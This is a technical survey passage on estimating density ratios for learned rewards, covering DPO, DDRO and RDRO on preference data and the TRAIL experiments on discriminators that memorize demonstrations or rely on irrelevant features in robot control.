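One common loss for ratio estimation is half the average of r² over the dispreferred samples minus the average of r over the preferred samples, where r is the estimated ratio. With unlimited data, this loss is lowest when r equals the true ratio p/q. With a finite sample, a large enough network can output zero at every dispreferred training point and ever larger values at the preferred ones, so the loss falls without limit. The logistic loss can't fall below zero, but it also keeps decreasing as the ratios at the preferred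 points grow.

Kato and Teshima's main experiment used small photographs. The preferred set contained vehicles, and the contrast set was an even mixture of vehicles and animals. The true ratio is therefore 2 for a vehicle and 0 for an animal, which gives a loss of −1. If the output is limited to 3, a network that gives 3 to each preferred training photo and 0 to every contrast photo has a loss of −3, even though half of the contrast photos are also vehicles. This wrong answer has a much lower loss than the true ratio, and the limit only determines how large the wrong ratios become. With 1,000 photos in each set, the networks trained this way failed to learn the ratio, with or without the limit.

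This is memorization, because a photo gets its high score only because it is in the training set. A discriminator's reward with this fault gives a high score to the recorded demonstrations and a low score to a new demonstration by the same expert. Discriminators in robot control can also overfit this way.

Kato and Teshima correct the loss as follows:

1. Choose a constant C below 1/R, where R is the largest value that the true ratio can take.
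2. C times p is then never greater than q. With unlimited data, the average of any non-negative function over q, minus C times its average over p, can't be negative.
3. Find the part of the loss that has this form. If it turns negative on the training sample, the network is fitting individual examples.
4. Replace any negative value with zero, so that fitting them further no longer lowers the loss.

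The corrected networks outperformed the others on new photos at both learning rates tested. But the correction requires choosing C, usually without knowing R. In a test with 50-dimensional normal distributions only half a nat apart, an uncorrected network had a mean squared error of 8.7. The corrected version had an error of 1.6 with the best C and 8.8 with the worst. A simple kernel method, which isn't flexible enough to memorize its training points, reached 1.8 without correction. Most of the gain therefore came from removing error caused by the network's flexibility.

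### A chain of intermediate distributions

If a classifier fails because its task is too easy, the task can be split into harder ones. This is the idea of telescoping, the method that Rhodes and colleagues proposed for crossing the density chasm. They build intermediate distributions m₁, m₂ and so on between p and q, train one classifier on each neighboring pair, and multiply the estimated ratios:

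p/q = (p/m₁) × (m₁/m₂) × … × (m_k/q).

All the intermediate densities cancel. The method samples from them by pairing a random preferred example with a random dispreferred one and blending the two in varying proportions. For the mugs, suitable blends follow normal distributions with variance 1 and centers at 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2. Neighboring distributions are then only half a nat apart, so 100 samples from each overlap heavily. The true slope of each log-ratio is 1, and the six slopes add up to 6.

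In the experiment with the narrow and wide curves, telescoping was more accurate with 100 samples than a single classifier with 100,000. It also correctly estimated divergences of up to 80 nats in the 320-dimensional test. A third experiment used images of handwritten digits, with Gaussian noise as the contrast set. A single classifier modeled the digits hardly better than the noise distribution did, while telescoping improved on the noise distribution by roughly 360 nats per image.

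The extra classifiers take computing time, but a bigger problem is that each one trains on data from only one part of the chain. To score a mug at +3, we also need the classifier that learned to tell −2 from −3, which had hardly any training data near +3. Rhodes and colleagues noted this mismatch and saw no harm from it in their experiments.

*Estimating the Density Ratio between Distributions with High Discrepancy* (Srivastava, Han and colleagues, 2023) showed that density-ratio estimates can be seriously wrong when they combine classifiers applied to samples unlike their training data. Its example used two narrow normal distributions, p and q, centered at −1 and 1, with three intermediate distributions. Each of the four classifiers was accurate on its own training distribution but inaccurate on samples from p and q, and the product of their estimated ratios was also inaccurate on those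 samples.

Yadin, Elata and Michaeli (2024), in *Classification Diffusion Models*, found that telescoping fails on CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs. They attribute this to the same mismatch and to small errors that add up along the chain. Their method trains one network to recognize how much noise an image contains, and adds a second loss that makes the network's gradient predict the noise itself. Without the second loss, the network's probabilities were accurate only for noise levels close to the correct one. Adding it made the method the first based on density ratios to generate convincing images more complex than handwritten digits. But one end of the chain has to be Gaussian noise, so the method doesn't directly compare two sets of behaviors.

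### One classifier for all the distributions

Srivastava and colleagues keep the intermediate distributions but train a single multinomial classifier to distinguish p, q and all the distributions between them. If every class has equally many samples, the best possible classifier gives class i the probability p_i divided by the sum of all the densities. Dividing the preferred class's probability by the dispreferred class's cancels that sum and leaves p/q.

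The classifier trains on samples from every distribution, so its training data cover all the places where any of them puts probability. In the example with the narrow curves, adding one Cauchy distribution was enough. Its bell-shaped curve has such heavy tails that it overlaps both of the others. In the gap between p and q, where a two-way classifier has no data, the classifier can learn from the Cauchy samples how quickly each density falls off.

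Someone has to find additional distributions that overlap with both data sets, which is easy in one dimension but harder for robot movements or text. The proof also assumes unlimited data and a fully flexible model. With finite data, a behavior outside all the training distributions still gets an arbitrary score.

### Learned features

Choi and colleagues keep the same classifier but transform its inputs. They first train a normalizing flow, a neural network whose transformation can be exactly reversed, on a mixture of the preferred and dispreferred examples. The flow maps the mixture to a standard normal distribution, so the two sets end up in different regions of one compact cloud of points. The classifier then trains on the transformed data. The flow stretches or squeezes space, which scales both densities at a point by the same factor and leaves their ratio unchanged.

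In the two-dimensional case, the flow made the estimated ratios much more accurate. But a flow trained only to help the classifier left the data in nearly their original shape and produced poor ratios.

Srivastava and colleagues object that a reversible transformation can't bring two distributions closer together. It leaves every density ratio unchanged, so a KL divergence of 18 nats is still 18 nats afterward, and the limits on sample size still apply. The flow can only change which functions are easy for the classifier to learn. When they tested the method on their own problems, it didn't work well.

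*Projection Pursuit Density Ratio Estimation* (2025) estimates the density ratio from low-dimensional projections of the data. This mainly addresses the difficulty of high-dimensional data, which is a separate problem from a large gap between the two distributions.

### Limiting the ratio

A different remedy is to estimate a quantity that can't become large. The relative density ratio, which Xu and colleagues use to evaluate image generators, compares p with an even mixture of p and q:

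p / (½p + ½q).

The ratio of p to the mixture lies between 0 and 2, and it equals 1 where the two densities are the same. It is twice D, the output of a perfect discriminator. The mixture has positive density wherever p does, so support mismatch can't cause a division by zero. For the same reason, the error bound of Xu and colleagues no longer needs the assumption that the ratio has an upper limit.

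One experiment compared the two ratios on one-dimensional normal distributions, using 1,000 samples from each distribution and identical networks. With the centers eight units apart, the squared Hellinger distance between p and q should be almost 1, but the ordinary ratio gave an estimate that was far too low. The relative ratio's estimate was almost exactly right on its own scale, where 0.293 means no overlap.

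The drawback of this stability is that large ratios become almost indistinguishable. For the mugs, the relative ratio rises only from 1.995 at x = 1 to 1.99999997 at x = 3, while the log-ratio triples from 6 to 18 nats. This matters little for detecting whether an image generator misses part of the data, but much more for a reward that has to rank good behaviors. The relative ratio has nevertheless been used to train language models on preferences.

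### Estimators from 2025 and 2026

Several recent methods extend telescoping to a continuous path of intermediate distributions from q to p. A network learns how fast the log-density at each x changes along the path, and integrating this rate over the whole path gives log(p/q). Computing the integral numerically takes many network evaluations per score, which requires a lot of computation if an agent needs a reward at every step. *Diffusion Secant Alignment for Score-Based Density Ratio Estimation* (2025) trains a network to predict the change over a whole stretch of the path, so the number of evaluations can be chosen freely. *One-Step Score-Based Density Ratio Estimation* (2026) computes part of the integral with a formula and needs only one step.

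These methods still learn a ratio between p and q, whereas an agent in training produces behavior that may resemble neither. Amalanshu, Squires and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Implicit Expected Log Density Ratios*, study this case, in which the quantity of interest is the average log-ratio over a third distribution, a. They prove a limit for any method that reports a range for this average and is right with probability 1 − δ for every possible a. Even if p and q are known exactly, the range from N samples of a is, with probability of at least 1 − 8δ, no narrower than

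KL(a from p) + KL(a from q) − 2 log N.

Doubling the number of samples lowers this minimum by just 1.4 nats. Like McAllester and Stratos's limit, this minimum applies to methods that assume nothing about a. Methods that make reasonable assumptions can do much better.

To reduce this error, Amalanshu and colleagues bend the path between p and q so that it passes through a, which lets the estimator train on samples of the behavior it will have to score. They added this detour to six estimators, including telescoping, multinomial classification and a new one of their own. One test compared an expert, a deliberately bad policy and a blend of the two in a grid world. Another used a pendulum with two policies trained on different rewards, and others used digits and encyclopedia articles. The detour usually reduced the error, and the gain tended to be larger when the distributions were further apart.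 Exceptions included the multinomial method in the grid world. The detour also adds settings to tune.

The grid-world and pendulum tests measured how accurate the averages were, but did not train an agent to raise them. Amalanshu and colleagues warn that optimizing such an average is harder than estimating it, because changing the agent can affect both the ratio and the behavior being scored.

### What an agent does with a wrong ratio

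Suppose the agent in the mug example maximizes an inflated ratio, starting from the dispreferred behavior, centered at −3. Its reward is the estimated log-ratio, w times x, and training subtracts one point for every nat of KL divergence from its starting behavior. As in the derivation of DPO, the best policy is the starting distribution multiplied by the exponential of the reward, then normalized. The result is a normal distribution with variance 1 and center −3 + w.

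With the correct slope of 6, the agent ends up at +3 and matches the expert exactly. With a slope of 12 it ends up at +9, and with a slope of 60 at +57, more than half a meter past the expert's mugs. The KL penalty can't prevent that last overshoot because the reward for each extra centimeter is ten times too high. Without the penalty, the agent would keep moving right forever even with the correct ratio, since 6x has no maximum.

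A saturated ratio doesn't show the agent which positions are better. If the reward is the relative ratio and the slope is again 60, the reward jumps from 0.005 to 1.995 between x = −0.1 and x = +0.1 and is nearly flat everywhere else. An agent that starts at −3 and tries positions between −5 and −1 gets almost no reward at any of them, so it can't learn which direction to move. If it happens to cross zero, it gets almost 2 wherever it puts the mug, and the reward barely distinguishes +3 from +30.

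The formulas for turning D into a reward are flat in different places. The reward log D rises steeply on the left, leading the agent from −3 to the mark, and then levels off. GAIL's −log(1 − D) is flat on the left and rises without limit on the right, so an agent that starts at −3 learns nothing, while one that gets past the mark keeps going.

Adversarial imitation can correct an overshoot because it retrains the discriminator on the agent's latest behavior. If the agent has moved to +57, the new dispreferred examples come from there, and the slope turns negative. With a frozen reward, the slope stays at 60, and the agent remains at +57.

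## When preferred and rejected responses do not overlap

Preference data for language models are an extreme case of barely overlapping samples. Suppose a model writes answers of 100 tokens and gives each token it picks a probability of 0.5. Each answer then has a probability of 0.5^100, or about 8 × 10⁻³¹. Even if we collect 10,000 preferred and 10,000 rejected answers to the same prompt, the chance that any answer appears in both sets is below 10⁻²².

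Even when the preferred and rejected samples share no responses, the distributions behind them may overlap. If a rater sorts a single pool of answers into preferred and rejected, the true density ratio is infinite only for an answer the rater always approves of. But when each answer occurs once, with one label, a preferred answer looks the same in the data whether the rater would approve of it 55% of the time or always.

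### Pairs that occur once

Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) analyze DPO on such data in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*. They assume that no response appears in more than one pair and that the model can set each response's probability separately. DPO's loss for a pair is −log σ(M), where the margin M is the implicit reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. The loss is 0.69 at a margin of 0, 0.0067 at 5 and 0.000045 at 10, and keeps falling as the margin grows.

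If ten raters had judged the pair and seven had picked the same response, the loss would be lowest at a margin of log(7/3), about 0.85. With a single judgment, the observed win rate is 100%, which the Bradley–Terry model can only match with an infinite margin. Fisch and colleagues point out that the coefficient β can slow the approach to that infinite margin but can't prevent it.

The loss also doesn't require the chosen response to be likely. Suppose the reference model gives the chosen and rejected responses a probability of 1% each. One trained model might give them 2% and 2 × 10⁻⁹, and another 0.01% and 10⁻¹¹. In both cases the chosen response is ten million times as probable as the rejected one, so the two models have the same loss. But the second puts 99.99% of its probability on responses that no rater compared.

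The assumptions are simplified, since real networks share parameters between responses and training usually stops after a few passes over the data. Still, Fisch and colleagues argue that practice is close to this case, because models have billions of parameters and each pair has only one judgment or at most a few. In their toy model that ignores word order, training moves probability toward strings that repeat a single word, the one whose count differs most between the chosen and rejected responses.

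One remedy is to train an explicit reward model first and then fit the implicit reward to its scores. The difference between two finite scores is a finite target, so the margin no longer grows without limit. This method finds the best possible model if it uses the true reward and its training pairs cover every response a model could write. The reward model can score extra pairs without raters, but no finite set of pairs covers every possible response. Explicit reward models can also be wrong about unfamiliar responses, so another version trains against the worst case over several reward models.

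### Direct density ratio optimization

Higuchi and Suzuki (2025), in *Direct Density Ratio Optimization*, do without pairs. Their method, DDRO, learns from single responses with the label "good" or "bad", and it aims to make the language model π match the distribution of good responses, p. It assumes that the reference model is a mixture of good and bad responses:

π_ref = t · p + (1 − t) · q.

Here t is the share of the reference model's responses that raters approve of, and it has to be the same for every prompt. The derivation takes four steps:

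1. Dividing the mixture by p gives π_ref/p = t + (1 − t) · q/p.
2. Solving for the density ratio gives q/p = (π_ref/p − t)/(1 − t).
3. Since p is unknown, the trained model π takes its place. The result, g = (π_ref/π − t)/(1 − t), is the model's estimate of q/p.
4. Training lowers the average of log(1 + g) over good responses plus the average of log(1 + 1/g) over bad ones.

If we write D for 1/(1 + g), this is the usual discriminator loss, so the language model itself serves as the classifier. With unlimited data, the loss is lowest when g equals q/p, which happens only if π equals p. The argument doesn't use the Bradley–Terry model, so it also holds when raters' preferences are cyclic.

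For finite data, Higuchi and Suzuki bound the error in three steps:

1. The trained model's true loss exceeds the best achievable loss by no more than the error of estimating losses from a sample. This error typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n examples.
2. The mean squared error of g is at most 2/μ times the loss, where μ is the smallest curvature of the convex function that defines the loss.
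3. Converting the error of g into an error of π adds a factor of (1 − t)²/(t²m²), where m is the smallest probability of any preferred response.

The average of (π − p)² over the preferred responses is therefore at most 2(1 − t)²/(t²m²μ) times the loss. The proof assumes that all the ratios stay within a bounded interval.

In practice, the gradients that update the model spiked. Setting t to one half shows how this can happen. Let r be π/π_ref for a rejected response. Its loss is −log(1 − r/2), apart from a constant, and the slope with respect to log r is r/(2 − r). The slope is 1 at r = 1, 19 at r = 1.9 and infinite at r = 2, beyond which the loss is undefined. A 100-token response doubles in probability if each token becomes 0.7% more likely, which can easily happen when training raises the probability of a similar response that raters liked.

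Higuchi and Suzuki removed the spikes by applying the function log σ to each term of the loss. But this moves the minimum. If the true q/p for a response is ρ, and we treat each response alone, the modified loss is lowest at

g = (2ρ − 1)/(2 − ρ)

for ρ between ½ and 2. Below that range the best g is zero, and above it the best g is infinite. Only ρ = 1 gives the correct ratio.

The effect is large in the earlier example of 2,000 rated answers, where the good answers were 60% A, 5% B and 35% C. The original loss with t at one half would lead the model to these shares. The modified loss is lowest at 90% A, 7% B and 3% C. A model with those shares writes more of what the rater approves of, so it may be better, but its distribution isn't the one described in the consistency proof.

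All the benchmark results come from the modified loss. Higuchi and Suzuki trained four models with up to seven billion parameters and compared DDRO with other methods, including Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO), which also learns from single labels. The largest model, LLaMA 7B, solved 9.9% of the GSM8K math problems after DDRO and 5.9% after KTO. On AlpacaEval, where a language model judges the responses, KTO did better with all four models.

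### Relative density ratio optimization

Takahashi, Iwata and colleagues (2026), in *Relative Density Ratio Optimization for Stable and Statistically Consistent Model Alignment*, keep the mixture assumption but estimate the relative density ratio. With α for the share of good responses, it is

p/π_ref = p/(αp + (1 − α)q).

The ratio is at most 1/α here, because its denominator is at least αp. With an even mixture, the limit was 2. If raters approve of a response with probability s, the ratio is s/α, so it reaches the limit only when they always approve of the response.

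The loss of their method, RDRO, follows from the classifier argument:

1. Replace p with the trained model. The log of the estimated ratio is T = log(π/π_ref), the same log-ratio that DPO uses.
2. Train a classifier to tell good responses from the reference model's responses. Its loss is the average of log(1 + e^(−T)) over the good responses plus the average of log(1 + e^T) over the reference model's.
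3. Because the reference model is a mixture, replace the second average with α times the average over good responses plus 1 − α times the average over bad ones.

Each good response then contributes (1 + α) log(1 + e^T) − T, and each bad one contributes (1 − α) log(1 + e^T).

The loss for a good response is lowest when π is 1/α times π_ref, so training raises the response's probability to that point and no further. With α at 0.39, that is 2.6 times the reference model's probability. Unlike in DPO, the model can't minimize the loss while its probability for good responses falls to almost zero. But the loss for a bad response keeps falling as T goes to minus infinity, so the margin between a good and a bad response that each occur once is still infinite at the optimum.

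Takahashi and colleagues prove that the average of (π − p)² over good responses is at most 2/(αμ) times the loss. A small loss means a small squared error in the relative ratio. Multiplying the error in the ratio by π_ref, which is at most 1, gives the error in probability. Averaging over good responses instead of the reference model's multiplies the average squared error by at most 1/α.

They tested the method on Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models. One data set, UF-G, has either a good or a bad response for each prompt, and the other, MIX-14K, has both. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval in percent, corrected for length, against responses from GPT-4 Turbo:

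| Model | KTO, UF-G | DDRO, UF-G | RDRO, UF-G | DDRO, MIX-14K | RDRO, MIX-14K | DPO, same data in pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 5.2 | 5.4 | 5.6 | 5.2 | 5.3 | 7.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 7.9 | 7.9 | 8.9 | 8.5 | 8.8 | 12.4 |
| Llama 3 3B | 9.9 | 12.1 | 12.6 | 12.5 | 12.7 | 10.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 9.3 | 15.7 | 17.3 | 17.3 | 17.1 | 16.0 |

RDRO's lead over DDRO and KTO on UF-G is statistically significant for both Llama models. On MIX-14K, RDRO and DDRO are about equal, and DPO beats both on the Qwen models. On Llama 3 8B, DDRO moved the log-ratios of good and bad responses far from zero, while RDRO moved them less and still widened the gap between them. RDRO's gradients were larger than those of the modified DDRO, but they didn't explode.

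The experiments don't satisfy the mixture assumption. Takahashi and colleagues used the same fixed data sets for all four models, which can't be samples from four different reference models. The target log-ratio in such training therefore includes a source term, the log of how much more common a response is in the data set than in the reference model's output. Takahashi and colleagues also note that the share of good responses can vary between prompts, although the results changed little when they varied α.

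### What the two bounds imply for a reward

In theory, RDRO's bound is far better. If the preferred responses include a 100-token response with a probability of 0.5 per token, m is at most 8 × 10⁻³¹, and the factor 1/m² in DDRO's bound is at least 10⁶⁰. DDRO's bound is then useless, because a squared difference between two probabilities can't exceed 1. When α is one half, the corresponding factor in RDRO's bound is 4/μ.

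The factor 1/m² comes partly from a loose step in the proof. Since π_ref/p is at least t, the third step also works with a factor of (1 − t)²/t², which does not depend on m. But μ can still depend on m. For the logistic loss, the curvature at a ratio g is 1/(g(1 + g)), which is tiny where bad responses are far more common than good ones. If raters approved of half the responses overall and of each one at least 10% of the time, q/p would never exceed 9. If the model's estimates also stayed below 9, μ would be at least 1/90, regardless of response length. The problem for DDRO is therefore a lack of overlap, not the low probability of each response.

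RDRO's proof has two gaps. It requires a limit on how fast the loss can change with the estimated ratio, but the logistic loss has no such limit near a ratio of zero, where training pushes the rejected responses. The proof also measures the model's flexibility by the probabilities it can assign, whereas the loss depends on ratios. Converting probabilities to ratios requires dividing by π_ref, which can bring back a factor of 10³⁰.

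Even if we accept both bounds as stated, they barely constrain a reward. Suppose every preferred response has a probability of at most 8 × 10⁻³¹. A model that assigned them all a probability of zero would have a mean squared error below 10⁻⁶⁰. If the bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, ruling out this model would take about 10¹²⁰ examples. Yet its log-ratio for every preferred response is minus infinity. A model that underestimated each of these probabilities by a factor of ten billion would have a similarly tiny squared error, but its log-ratios would be 23 nats too low.

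An earlier line of the RDRO proof is more useful because it bounds the squared error of the relative ratio itself. If the ratio is typically off by 0.1, the log-ratio of a response with a true ratio of 2 is off by about 0.05 nats. For a response with a true ratio of 0.01, the same error can change the log-ratio by several nats or make it minus infinity. A reward learned this way could be accurate for responses that raters usually like and very inaccurate for those they usually reject.

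Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) also avoid such tiny probabilities in *TokenRatio* by matching ratios for each next token instead of for whole responses. They assume that each token of the chosen response is preferred to the token at the same position in the rejected one, with a correction for the different text before it. But a long stretch of preceding text also occurs only once, so a flexible model trained with the logistic loss can still push the margins toward infinity.

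### Coverage of unseen responses

Reinforcement learning theorists describe this problem with coverage conditions, which limit how much more probable a response can be under a trained model π than under the reference model π_ref that produced the data. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) compares two of them. Global coverage requires π/π_ref to stay below a constant C for every response and every model that training could produce. Local coverage requires this only for models within a certain KL divergence of the reference model.

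DPO's shortfall from the best possible model is provably at most of order C√ε, where ε is the mean squared error of the implicit reward on the reference model's responses. If training could produce a model that always gives one particular 100-token answer, C would be about 10³⁰, and ε would have to be below 10⁻⁶⁰ for the bound to be useful.

Without global coverage, DPO can fail even when its reward is nearly correct on the data. Suppose the reference model writes each of two responses half the time and never writes a third. Both responses have a true reward of zero, so the best model is the reference model. If the implicit rewards are too low by 0.1 and β is 0.1, each response's probability is e⁻¹ times what it should be. The remaining 63% of the probability goes to the third response, so the KL divergence from the reference model is infinite.

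*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu et al., 2024) gives a similar example with a single comparison. DPO's loss is lowest whenever the rejected response has zero probability, so a model can minimize it by writing the chosen response 10% of the time and an unseen one 90% of the time. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the usual reinforcement learning algorithm for language models, can't reach this solution. It samples from the model during training and penalizes divergence from the reference model on those samples, including responses outside the preference data.

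Song and colleagues show that this kind of training needs only local coverage, provided that the reward model's scores lie between −R and R. After subtracting the KL penalty, the trained model's reward must be at least as high as the reference model's, whose penalty is zero. β times the KL divergence therefore can't exceed the gain in reward, which is at most 2R. With R at 1 and β at 0.1, the KL divergence is at most 20 nats. But even local coverage can be poor. A model within 20 nats of the reference model can give a response a probability of one half when that is about 10¹⁷ times its probability under the reference model.

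Both examples give the unseen response a reference probability of exactly zero, which no ordinary language model does. Xu and colleagues therefore ran an experiment with eight prompts and eight possible responses. DPO raised the probability of one unseen response from 0.11 to 0.23. The explicit reward model also scored some unseen responses too highly, but the KL penalty kept PPO from exploiting those errors.

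They then trained Llama 2 7B on data about safe and helpful answers. DPO reached a safety rate of 55% when the starting model had not trained on these data, and 72% when it had first trained on the safe responses. PPO reached 99.5% without that step. DPO's improvement fits the coverage explanation, although the extra training also taught the model safe answers directly.

Song and colleagues add the missing penalty to DPO in a method called HyPO, which samples unlabeled responses from the model during training. On a summarization task with Pythia 2.8B, the win rate rose from 44% to 51%, and the KL divergence from the reference model fell from 69 to 49 nats.

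Moving probability to unseen responses is sometimes correct. Song and colleagues also describe a case in which the best response is missing from the data, but its features are related to those of the responses that raters compared. DPO can then raise the probability of the best response while lowering the probabilities of both responses in the data. This depends on the model generalizing in the right direction, which the preference data alone can't guarantee.

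### Chi-squared regularization

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that the KL penalty is too weak because it grows only with the logarithm of π/π_ref. They add a penalty based on the chi-squared divergence, which grows with the ratio itself. This changes DPO's implicit reward in the loss from β log z to β(z + log z), where z is π/π_ref. If rewards range from 0 to R, the largest ratio in the optimal model is on the order of 1 + R/β, compared with exp(R/β) for the KL penalty alone. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, these are 11 and about 22,000.

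In one of their examples, the reference model has four possible responses. It writes a safe response half the time, each of two rare responses 0.5% of the time, and a poor response otherwise. The safe response has a reward of 0.5, one rare response has a reward of 1, and the other two responses have a reward of 0. The learner knows all this except which rare response is the good one. With 100 comparisons, there is a 13% chance that neither rare response appears, and the learner may then guess wrong.

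With β at 0.1 and a wrong guess, the model trained with DPO writes the worthless rare response 60% of the time and the safe one 40%. Its average reward is 0.20, less than the reference model's 0.255. With the chi-squared term, the model writes the worthless response 3% of the time and the safe one 93%, for an average reward of 0.47. Neither method finds the best response, because that would require data on it.

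Fisch and others add a term to DPO that keeps the reference model's responses likely. Huang and colleagues also prove, in the 2025 version of their paper, that this isn't enough in general. The existing guarantees for such methods require the set of possible models to be convex, which isn't true of neural networks.

Their own guarantee assumes that the reference model produced the data, that raters follow the Bradley–Terry model, and that every response has nonzero probability under the reference model. It requires good coverage only for the model we want to compete with. The number of comparisons needed grows with the average of π/π_ref over that model's responses, and exponentially with the range of the rewards.

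This average can be small even for long texts. If the target is the distribution of good responses and the mixture assumption holds, the ratio never exceeds 1/α, so the average is at most 2 when half the responses are good. If the target is a model that always writes one ideal 100-token answer, the average is about 10³⁰. Preference data can therefore be enough for a model to learn to write like the responses raters approve of, but not to find one excellent answer that the reference model almost never writes, unless the model generalizes correctly from other answers.

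## Robot-control experiments with discriminator rewards

An agent trained only on a discriminator's score can score poorly on the true task reward for three reasons. The discriminator may rely on a feature that is typical of expert data but irrelevant to the task, such as the color of a gripper. It may have memorized the individual demonstrations. Or the formula that converts its output into a reward may favor something other than resemblance to expert data, such as long episodes.

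Held-out demonstrations, which the expert recorded but the discriminator never trained on, help distinguish these causes. A discriminator that relies on gripper color also scores them high, because they show the same gripper, while one that memorized its training demonstrations scores them low. A fault in the formula remains even if the discriminator gives everything the same score.

### Why irrelevant features take over

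In *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2019), Żołna, Reed and colleagues at DeepMind trained simulated robot arms with a discriminator that takes single video frames as input. Early in training, the arm rarely gets near the block it should lift, so the discriminator can tell the agent from the expert by this failure. Once the agent lifts the block as well as the expert does, the discriminator can lower its loss only by using the remaining differences, which have nothing to do with the task.

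The density ratio shows the same shift. If a relevant feature t and an irrelevant feature u are independent within each data set, then

log(p/q) = log[p(t)/q(t)] + log[p(u)/q(u)].

As the agent improves, the first term goes to zero. If the agent can't change u, the second term stays constant and has the same role as the source term that appears when good and bad examples come from different pools.

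A term that is the same for all the agent's actions can still shrink the differences in reward between them, because GAIL's reward, −log(1 − D), flattens out at low scores. If the irrelevant term is zero, raising the relevant term from 0 to 2 nats raises the reward by 1.43. If the gripper's color makes the irrelevant term −10 nats, the same improvement raises the reward by only 0.0003. The log-ratio reward would preserve the full 2 nats if the discriminator were exact. But a discriminator that already separates the agent's data from the demonstrations by color gains almost nothing from learning the relevant term.

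Żołna and colleagues note that this problem may be worse in robot control than in image generation, because an image generator controls every pixel the discriminator receives, while a robot cannot control the lighting or the starting positions of objects.

### Gripper color and extra blocks

For each task, people recorded 100 demonstrations by steering the arm with a hand controller. An episode lasts 200 steps and earns one point for every step in which the task is solved. Żołna and colleagues used these points only to grade the results. They compared plain GAIL with their own method, TRAIL, which changes the discriminator's training and ends some practice episodes early. They also tested GAIL with early stopping, which ends some practice episodes early but keeps GAIL's usual discriminator training.

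TRAIL reached the level of the human demonstrators on four tasks: lifting a block, stacking blocks, stacking a banana and inserting a block. Plain GAIL learned to lift a block when no other objects were present but failed at the harder tasks. An agent given both the demonstrations and the true reward also learned only to lift. The true reward is zero until the task is solved, whereas a discriminator can reward partial progress.

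Two tests deliberately introduced irrelevant differences. In one, the gripper in the demonstrations was a different shade from the agent's, as might happen when a real robot gets worn or scratched. GAIL with early stopping got worse at lifting, even though its training images had randomly altered brightness and contrast. TRAIL outperformed the demonstrators.

The other test added a blue and a green block to the table and left the robot's appearance unchanged. The table shows the best average score in the first 12 hours of training:

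| Task | GAIL with early stopping | TRAIL |
|---|---|---|
| Lift the red block | about 165 | about 155 |
| Lift the red block, two extra blocks on the table | about 30 | about 180 |

The extra blocks hardly affected behavioral cloning, which trains a policy to predict the expert's actions and uses no discriminator. The task itself had therefore not become much harder.

### Memorized block positions

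Żołna and colleagues found that the GAIL discriminators had memorized the blocks' starting positions in all 100 demonstrations and used them to tell the expert from the agent. To check this, they started the agent's training episodes from arrangements copied from the demonstrations, so that the starting positions no longer distinguished the two. GAIL with early stopping then did much better, even though the evaluation episodes still began from new arrangements.

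The experiments also included 25 extra demonstrations that were kept out of training. The discriminator from GAIL with early stopping scored the training demonstrations close to 1 and the held-out ones below 0.5, so it classified the held-out human demonstrations as the agent's. TRAIL's discriminator scored both sets about equally throughout training. The gap in GAIL's scores is direct evidence of memorization, because the two sets differ only in whether the discriminator trained on them.

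A further experiment imitated a discriminator that has memorized everything, by giving a reward of 1 for every demonstration frame and 0 for every agent frame. An agent trained with this reward still scored about half as much as TRAIL at lifting, but fewer than 5 points with the extra blocks. The agent could learn something because the learning algorithm also trains on the stored demonstrations, which have a reward of 1. Moderate success at an easy task is therefore weak evidence that a discriminator has learned what makes behavior good.

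### Constraining sets and early stopping

TRAIL stops the discriminator from using irrelevant features without anyone having to list them:

1. Collect the first 10 frames of the demonstrations and of the agent's episodes. Nobody has started on the task yet, so any difference between these two constraining sets is irrelevant.
2. Train the discriminator on ordinary frames, as in GAIL.
3. Measure its accuracy on the constraining sets. If it is 50% or more, reverse the training objective for those frames, which makes the discriminator unlearn the features it used.

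The extra blocks and the gripper are visible from the first frame, so this procedure covers both. In a test that combined the two changes, GAIL learned nothing useful, while frames from a robot moving at random worked about as well as early frames. Any number of early frames from 1 to 20 gave good results, and performance gradually fell with more. The check would miss an irrelevant difference that appears only later in an episode, and Żołna and colleagues acknowledge that suitable sets are hard to build for some tasks.

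When the agent performs well, its frames look like the expert's, which pushes the discriminator to use irrelevant features to tell them apart. TRAIL therefore uses early stopping, restarting an episode once the discriminator's score has been above the episode's median for 10 steps in a row. The agent's data then contain few successes, so the discriminator continues to associate success with the expert.

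Early stopping is a deliberate distortion of the density ratio. With an exact ratio, an agent that matched the expert would get the same reward for every frame. Early stopping keeps q low for successful frames, so they continue to earn more. This may also help explain how TRAIL's agents could outperform the people they imitated. But early stopping was not enough for the harder tasks, and without constraining sets the agent failed completely at insertion.

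### Generic regularization and causal invariance

The usual remedy for an overfitted network is regularization, which limits the complexity of the functions it can learn. Żołna and colleagues argue that this can't solve the problem in general. To reward lifting, the discriminator must locate the red block, and a network that can do this can also locate the blue one. If gripper color is easier to detect than a good grasp, strong regularization may even stop the discriminator from recognizing the grasp while it can still detect the color.

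The experiments mostly support the argument. Spectral normalization, which limits how sharply a network's output can change with its input, helped slightly, but GAIL still failed with the extra blocks. Random changes to the training images were necessary but not sufficient. Without them, TRAIL's score with the extra blocks fell from about 180 to about 10. A small discriminator on top of a fixed network with random weights did better than the other GAIL versions but clearly worse than TRAIL, so some generic restrictions help, but less than TRAIL does.

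Another approach is to look for features that relate to the label in the same way in every data source. In *Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance*, Ovinnikov and Buhmann (2023) multiply the discriminator's logit by a number w. For each source, they calculate the slope of the loss with respect to w at w = 1 and add its square to the loss. The slope is zero when the discriminator's confidence is right for that source.

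Suppose a feature identifies the right label 88% of the time in two sources, and the discriminator gives it a logit of ±2, which corresponds to 88% confidence. The slope is then zero in both sources, so there is no penalty. If the feature is instead always right in one source and right half the time in the other, the slopes with the same logits are −0.24 and 0.76. Only a logit of zero removes the penalty in the second source, so training pushes the discriminator to ignore the feature.

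The method assumes that the data come from varied sources, such as several experts or several stages of the agent's training. It can't detect an irrelevant feature that separates expert from agent equally well in all of them, such as gripper color when every demonstration shows the same dark gripper and the agent's gripper is light.

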